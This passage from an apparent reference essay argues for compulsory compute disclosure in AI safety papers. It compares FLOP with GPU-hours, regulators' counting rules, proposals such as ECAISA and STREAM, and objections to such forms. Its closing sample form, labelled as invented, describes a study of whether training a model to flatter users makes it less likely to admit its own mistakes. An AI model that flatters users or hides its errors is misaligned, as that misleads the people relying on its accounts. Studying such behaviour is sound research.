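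Outside researchers can still apply their own standard to such reports. *What Carries Forward?* (2026), which studies what developers disclose about pretraining from one model release to the next, uses separate criteria for compute, hardware and the compute provider. To meet the hardware criterion, a developer must give the type and amount of hardware used for the particular model, so a general statement about the company's chips doesn't count.

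The standard requires only one significant figure for compute and hardware hours, so a developer could meet it without revealing exact figures. Rounding to one significant figure changes a number by at most a third, far less than the factor of three that Epoch AI allows for its "Confident" estimates. But a low score has no formal consequences, whereas a conference can refuse to review a paper.

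## Should full compute disclosure be compulsory, and what should it contain?

Conferences should make authors fill in a short compute form, but it should accept ranges and let authors withhold a figure if they explain why. Reporting has been mostly voluntary in recent years, and perhaps a fifth of papers give any indication of how much compute their experiments used.

The best argument for compulsory disclosure is that a group can be hurt by reporting honestly when others don't. A paper that lists 40 failed runs looks wasteful next to one that lists only the run that worked. Navaie makes the same point about stricter research standards in general, arguing that a laboratory that adopts them alone takes on extra work while its competitors carry on as before. If disclosure is compulsory, no group stands out for reporting its failed runs.

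### FLOP or GPU-hours?

"Please Report Your Compute", an article in Communications of the ACM, gives six reasons for disclosure: repeating experiments, comparing models, seeing who can afford to train large ones, studying how performance grows with scale, anticipating new capabilities and regulating advanced systems. All but the first involve comparing models trained on different chips, often years apart, so it makes sense that the article calls for reporting the FLOP of the final run instead of hardware and training time.

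CVPR's 2026 form accepted hours as well as FLOP, because hours are easier to track. Hours are also more useful to someone repeating an experiment, provided the paper names the chip. A replicator has to reserve particular chips for a particular time, and unless the paper gives the logged hours, they have to guess the utilisation to convert FLOP to hours. The longest fine-tuning attack in *Deep Ignorance*, for example, would take around nine H100-hours at 40% utilisation but 35 at 10%.

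A FLOP count is a good check on reported hours, which include idle time and don't convert exactly from one chip to another. Authors don't need to calculate it. If they report the model's size, the number of training tokens and which parameters they trained, readers can calculate it with the 6ND or 4ND formula, which also avoids the errors that measuring tools can introduce.

A paper should have to report the chip, the GPU-hours, the model and the number of tokens, while FLOP can be optional. For work done through an API, it should have to report the exact model version and the number of input and output tokens instead.

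### Counting rules written for regulators

The most detailed rules for counting compute come from people who want to regulate AI companies. Heim and Koessler's policy paper *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024), which shares its main title with the later study for the European Commission, explains why regulators want the number. Training compute is a rough, early sign of how capable and risky a model might be, so regulators can use it as a first filter to decide which models need closer examination. This use doesn't depend on whether anyone else could repeat the training.

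Heim and Koessler note that there is no standard way to measure training compute, but argue that the exact details are not critical because the compute used in the largest runs grows about fourfold each year. At that rate, a 30% error equals a little over two months of growth. The same error matters more to a student with a fixed number of GPU-hours.

They recommend following Frontier Model Forum's *Issue Brief*, a short set of counting rules from an association of large AI developers. Several of the rules give a poor answer when the question is what a repeat would take:

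| Item | Forum's rule for training compute | What a replicator needs |
|---|---|---|
| Calculations repeated to save memory | Leave out | Hours that include them, and a note that the software did this |
| Discarded versions and branches | Leave out | A separate figure for development |
| Number format | Treat all operations equally | The format, because it affects speed and memory |
| Several variants of one model | Report only the best in a fixed period | The number of runs and the size of each |
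| Approximations that change the total by less than 5% | Allow | The same |

The rule excluding repeated calculations is reasonable for a legal threshold, since the repetition saves memory without making the model more capable. It would cut the FLOP figure for one *Deep Ignorance* run by about a quarter, but someone repeating the run with the same chips and software would still need just as many GPU-hours.

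The brief also allows a hardware-based estimate, which it describes as chip-days multiplied by the chip's peak speed, with no adjustment for utilisation. For the same run, this formula gives 5.6 × 10²² FLOP, 2.4 times the work the model needed. It might be accurate enough for a quick check on whether a model could be near a threshold, but authors shouldn't use it in a paper.

Casper, Bailey and Schreier disagree with the Forum about both discarded branches and repeated calculations. In February 2025 they proposed seven principles for cost and compute accounting, meant to make the totals harder to game, avoid discouraging companies from reducing risks, and give consistent answers across companies and countries. They want companies to account for cost and compute separately and to include contributions from other models, so they objected to leaving R1 out of the DeepSeek-V3 figure.

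The Forum leaves out discarded branches because developers don't explicitly include information from them in the final model. That is true of the model's parameters, but a team that tries ten mixtures of training data and keeps the best one has also learned from the other nine. However, a team may use the same failed experiment to plan several models, which makes it unclear which model's total should include it. The amounts can be large, since leaving out development would remove most of Olmo 3's GPU-hours.

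A paper can avoid this dispute by reporting compute for the final runs and the development work separately, since readers can use both figures. This is harder for a regulator, because a threshold has to apply to a single total.

Regulators also disagree with their advisers about fine-tuning. Recital 111 of the EU's AI Act includes pretraining, the generation of artificial training data and fine-tuning in a model's cumulative compute. Heim and Koessler would count only pretraining. They argue that the known relationships between compute and performance are based on pretraining, and that nobody can keep measuring every later modification. They also argue that later training usually adds only about 1% to pretraining compute. The largest addition they knew of was 14%, apart from a small robotics model.

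The proposal to count only pretraining compute is now outdated even for regulation. Epoch AI's *Three issues undermining compute-based AI policies* estimates that pretraining made up 90–99% of training compute when the AI Act was drafted, but says developers have since shifted towards distillation, synthetic data and reasoning training, which regulatory counts often miss. The rule would be of little use in safety papers, because a group that fine-tuned someone else's model would have no pretraining compute of its own to report.

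The EU's wider list works better for papers, especially because it includes the compute used to generate training data, which the token counts in *Teaching Claude Why* leave out.

The European Commission's thresholds have little bearing on most safety research. Its guidelines treat a model as general-purpose if its training took more than 10²³ FLOP and it can generate language, or generate images or video from text. Training the adapter in *An Emergent Mirage* took less than a hundred-thousandth of that compute. A *Deep Ignorance* model comes closer. It would have exceeded the threshold suggested in the draft guidelines, which was 10²² FLOP according to *EU Commission* (2025), a comparison of the draft and final guidelines by the law firm Orrick.

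### Why safety work can't be exempt

Casper and colleagues would exempt work done to reduce risks, which is sensible for a legal threshold. Suppose a company is just below the limit and could make its model safer with another month of training. If that month counted, the company could avoid extra regulation by skipping it.

The same exemption would let a safety paper omit most or all of its compute. The whole *Deep Ignorance* project could qualify, so the paper could truthfully report zero. Even a narrow exemption that covered only the data filter would hide how little the filter added to the training compute. A developer deciding whether to adopt the filter would want to know that amount.

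The exemption would also be hard to apply. Training a model to follow instructions can make it both safer and more useful, and authors would have to decide how much of the compute to assign to safety and how much to usefulness. There is no reason to require this split in a paper, which has no compute threshold to stay below.

### Do proposals for safety research ask for compute?

Two proposals from 2026 would set stricter standards for safety research, but neither asks how much compute an experiment used.

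Vishwarupe and colleagues want NeurIPS to require a list of safety claims from anyone who writes that an advanced model is safe enough, or below some level of danger. Authors would normally publish the evidence for each claim. If the evidence was too sensitive to publish, they would show it to a confidential panel. If even the panel couldn't see it, they could mention the claim as background but not use it to argue that the model was fit for release.

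The proposed checklist has five questions. The first is whether the paper makes the kind of claim the checklist covers, and the rest are about the level of disclosure, the test materials, the exact system tested and the statistical uncertainty. None asks for GPU-hours, tokens or cost. The closest item is the "training config", which a table of required evidence lists for claims that a training method reduced bad behaviour. That would often be enough to estimate the final run's compute. However, an invented submission in the appendix, about a test with 2,400 prompts, lists grading instructions and a way to identify the exact model but not the number of tokens used.

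This is an odd omission in a proposal about reproducibility, because a reader could have every prompt and still be unable to afford the test. Adding one question would fix it, and the confidential panel could also review compute figures that a company won't publish. A full panel review probably wouldn't be practical, because the planned trial covers at most five papers per conference cycle, at an estimated 40 to 60 hours of panel time each. For proprietary material that isn't dangerous, the proposal allows a single reviewer to sign a public statement instead, which would be enough for compute figures.

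Navaie comes slightly closer with ECAISA, a code of eight principles. Its rule on disclosing advantages that a replicator wouldn't have covers proprietary compute but doesn't require researchers to say how much they used. A company could comply by writing that it had used an internal cluster, and readers wouldn't know whether a replication needed four GPUs or four thousand.

The code's "disclosure ladder" is more useful. It has four levels: full publication, publication with parts removed, access for vetted outsiders, and delayed release. Navaie designed it for code, data and model parameters, but it would suit compute figures just as well. The code's requirements also increase with the stakes, with the fewest for exploratory work and the most for claims that would justify deploying a model.

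Navaie worries that stricter standards will favour well-equipped groups, and suggests paying for replications with public compute credits and setting aside 5–10% of safety-research funding for attempts to refute important claims. Funders couldn't budget sensibly for this without compute disclosure, because they would need to know how many GPU-hours each replication was likely to take.

STREAM, a standard for how AI companies report tests for dangerous capabilities, asks for some information about compute. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025) sets out 28 criteria for reporting tests of chemical and biological knowledge. For full credit on one of them, a company has to state the test's resource limits, such as the maximum time or number of tokens per answer. A report that omitted these limits but met the rest of that criterion would lose only half a point.

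Readers can sometimes calculate a maximum total from a reported limit. The standard's examples of good reporting mention 48 questions, ten complete runs, five answers per question and a limit of 16,384 tokens per answer. If all four figures described the same test, the model could have written at most 39 million tokens, not counting retries. At GPT-6 Astra's September 2026 price, that would cost just under $2,000. The true figure could be much lower, since few answers would reach the limit.

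The limits also matter because a model that gets more tokens or more attempts may score higher. A low score on a dangerous-capability test could therefore simply mean that the company didn't let the model work for long. The compute used in these tests affects whether the safety conclusion is right, as well as who can check it, so a reader who sees a reassuring score should want to know how much compute the company used.

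Outsiders can apply STREAM without waiting for companies to adopt it. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025) applied it to three reports that companies had published on advanced models before the standard existed. Outsiders could assess compute reporting in safety posts on company websites the same way. McCaslin and colleagues also mention two earlier proposals that cover compute more directly: "Audit Cards", which include the compute available to the auditors, and an evaluation checklist that includes compute budgets.

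### Objections to a compulsory rule

Disclosure takes little work if researchers keep records from the start, but some will object to another form, and it would be a burden if they had to reconstruct a year of experiments the week before a deadline. CVPR estimated that its hardware and compute sections would take 15 to 20 minutes together. McCaslin and colleagues wrote sample answers for their own standard and found that a few sentences were enough for many of the criteria. The median project in the Hao survey lasted about four months, so a conference should announce the rule well before it takes effect to let researchers keep records from the start. For very small studies, one line could be enough, such as "under ten GPU-hours in total, on one A100".

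Software could record much of the compute use. Shared clusters usually run a scheduling program that logs which chips each job reserved and for how long, and API providers keep records of tokens and charges. A team that labels its jobs with a project name and uses a separate API account for each project can add up its usage at the end.

Communications of the ACM goes further and calls on the developers of PyTorch, TensorFlow and JAX, which researchers use to build most models, to add automatic compute measurement because existing tools are unreliable. Built-in measurement would help, but conferences don't need to wait for it before asking for compute hours.

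Companies object more strongly that compute figures can reveal trade secrets. Suppose a company reports that it fine-tuned a model on 3 million tokens using 1.8 × 10¹⁸ FLOP. Anyone can divide the FLOP by six times the number of tokens and learn that the model uses about 100 billion parameters per token. Outsiders can make the same estimate from GPU-hours, a little less precisely.

A range would protect most of that information. If the company said only that the run took between 10¹⁸ and 10¹⁹ FLOP, the model could have from 56 billion to 560 billion active parameters. A total for the whole project would reveal even less about the model, because it would combine runs of different lengths. From either figure, readers could still tell whether the work would take hours or months on a typical university's hardware. The exact figure also matters less for a closed model, since outsiders can't repeat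 the run.

Competitors might also learn from a large compute total that a company is investing heavily in a line of research. Such clues lose their value quickly, so this is a reason to delay disclosure more than to withhold it permanently. A company could give a range at publication and the exact figure a year later, following the last step of Navaie's ladder.

Confidential disclosure is another option. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* notes that several developers already share details of their tests with government safety institutes and other outside bodies. *What information should be shared with whom “before and during training”?* (2025) proposes that companies disclose the expected compute of a major training run in advance, either publicly or to trusted parties such as their home governments. McCaslin and colleagues would give full credit for details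 too sensitive to publish if an independent body had seen them and provided a statement about them. A similar statement could work for compute. It would show that the figure exists and that somebody has checked it, but it wouldn't help a student plan a replication. Authors should therefore have to say why they can't publish a range.

Another worry is that reviewers will judge papers by their budgets. CVPR avoided this by never showing reviewers the forms. A conference could instead hide the form until after the decision on the paper, then publish it with the paper. Reviewers could still often guess the scale from the experiments, and someone else would have to check the form because reviewers couldn't see it.

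Authors could cheat, most easily by leaving out failed runs, which nobody outside the project can see. Navaie suggests random checks on accepted papers, whether or not their results are controversial. If NeurIPS had checked 5% of the 5,285 papers from 2025 in the McGinness count, comparing each form with the project's logs for 20 minutes, the 264 or so checks would have taken about 88 hours. For commercial clusters, Heim and Koessler point out that the company renting out the chips can confirm how much compute a customer used without revealing proprietary details.

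Checks would still miss some cheating, such as a group running its pilots under another project's name. Conferences can reduce the temptation by keeping the form out of acceptance decisions and by not offering efficiency awards like CVPR's. Authors should face a penalty for leaving the form blank or making up figures, but not for using a lot of compute.

A compulsory number can look more reliable than it is. A team that has lost half its logs might write "1,347.6 GPU-hours" because the form requires a number. The form should ask for each number to two significant figures, along with its source, and for a range wherever the authors are estimating. Even a rough range from the authors is likely to be better than an outsider's estimate, especially for runs that the paper doesn't mention.

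These objections justify exceptions for company models and allowances for poor records, but they don't justify leaving basic facts about compute out of an ordinary academic study. Authors should have to answer every question on the form, but "between 20 and 40 hours" or "withheld, because it would reveal the model's size" should count as an answer.

### What a completed form could look like

The form below was made up for this reference, and the study in it is invented. It has two lines that existing conference forms lack. One gives the cost of the smallest replication worth doing, which the authors can work out far more easily than anyone else. The other, based on Navaie's principle, lists any advantages the authors had that outsiders don't share.

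Readers can also use the answers to run simple checks. The reported training took 1.2 × 10¹⁸ FLOP and 5.4 hours on an A100, whose peak speed is 312 trillion FLOP/s. That implies a utilisation of about 19%, which is believable for a small job. Development accounts for roughly three-quarters of the GPU-hours, though the team had to estimate part of its development use. API costs assume $4 per million input tokens and $20 per million output tokens.

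| Item | Answer |
|---|---|
| Question | Does training a model to flatter users make it less likely to admit its own mistakes? |
| Starting model | Open-weight, 8 billion parameters, 16-bit format; compute for its original training not included |
| Training method | Adapters in every layer, with all other parameters fixed |
| Training tokens | 6 million per run (6,000 examples averaging 500 tokens, each used twice) |
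| Reported runs | Six: three on flattering answers and three on neutral ones |
| Hardware | One A100 with 80 GB on a university cluster; the job needed 31 GB |
| GPU-hours for reported training | 5.4, or 0.9 per run (from logs) |
| GPU-hours for reported tests | 3.0 (from logs) |
| API use for grading | GPT-5.6 Sol, September 2026; 28,800 answers; 20.2 million input and 0.58 million output tokens; $92 |
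| API use for training data | Same model; 15,000 examples written, 12,000 kept; 4.5 million input and 6 million output tokens; $138 |
| Development, GPU-hours | 23 to 29: 16 for choosing settings, 1.1 for failed runs, and 6 to 12 for an abandoned version with a larger model (estimated, as the logs are lost) |
| Development, API use | 13 million input and 0.4 million output tokens; $60 |
| Project total | 32 to 38 GPU-hours and $290 in API charges |
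| FLOP for reported training (optional) | 1.2 × 10¹⁸, calculated as 4ND for each of six runs |
| Smallest useful repeat | Two runs on each kind of data, using the released examples: 5.6 GPU-hours and $61 for grading |
| Advantages outsiders don't share | None |
| Figures withheld, and why | None |
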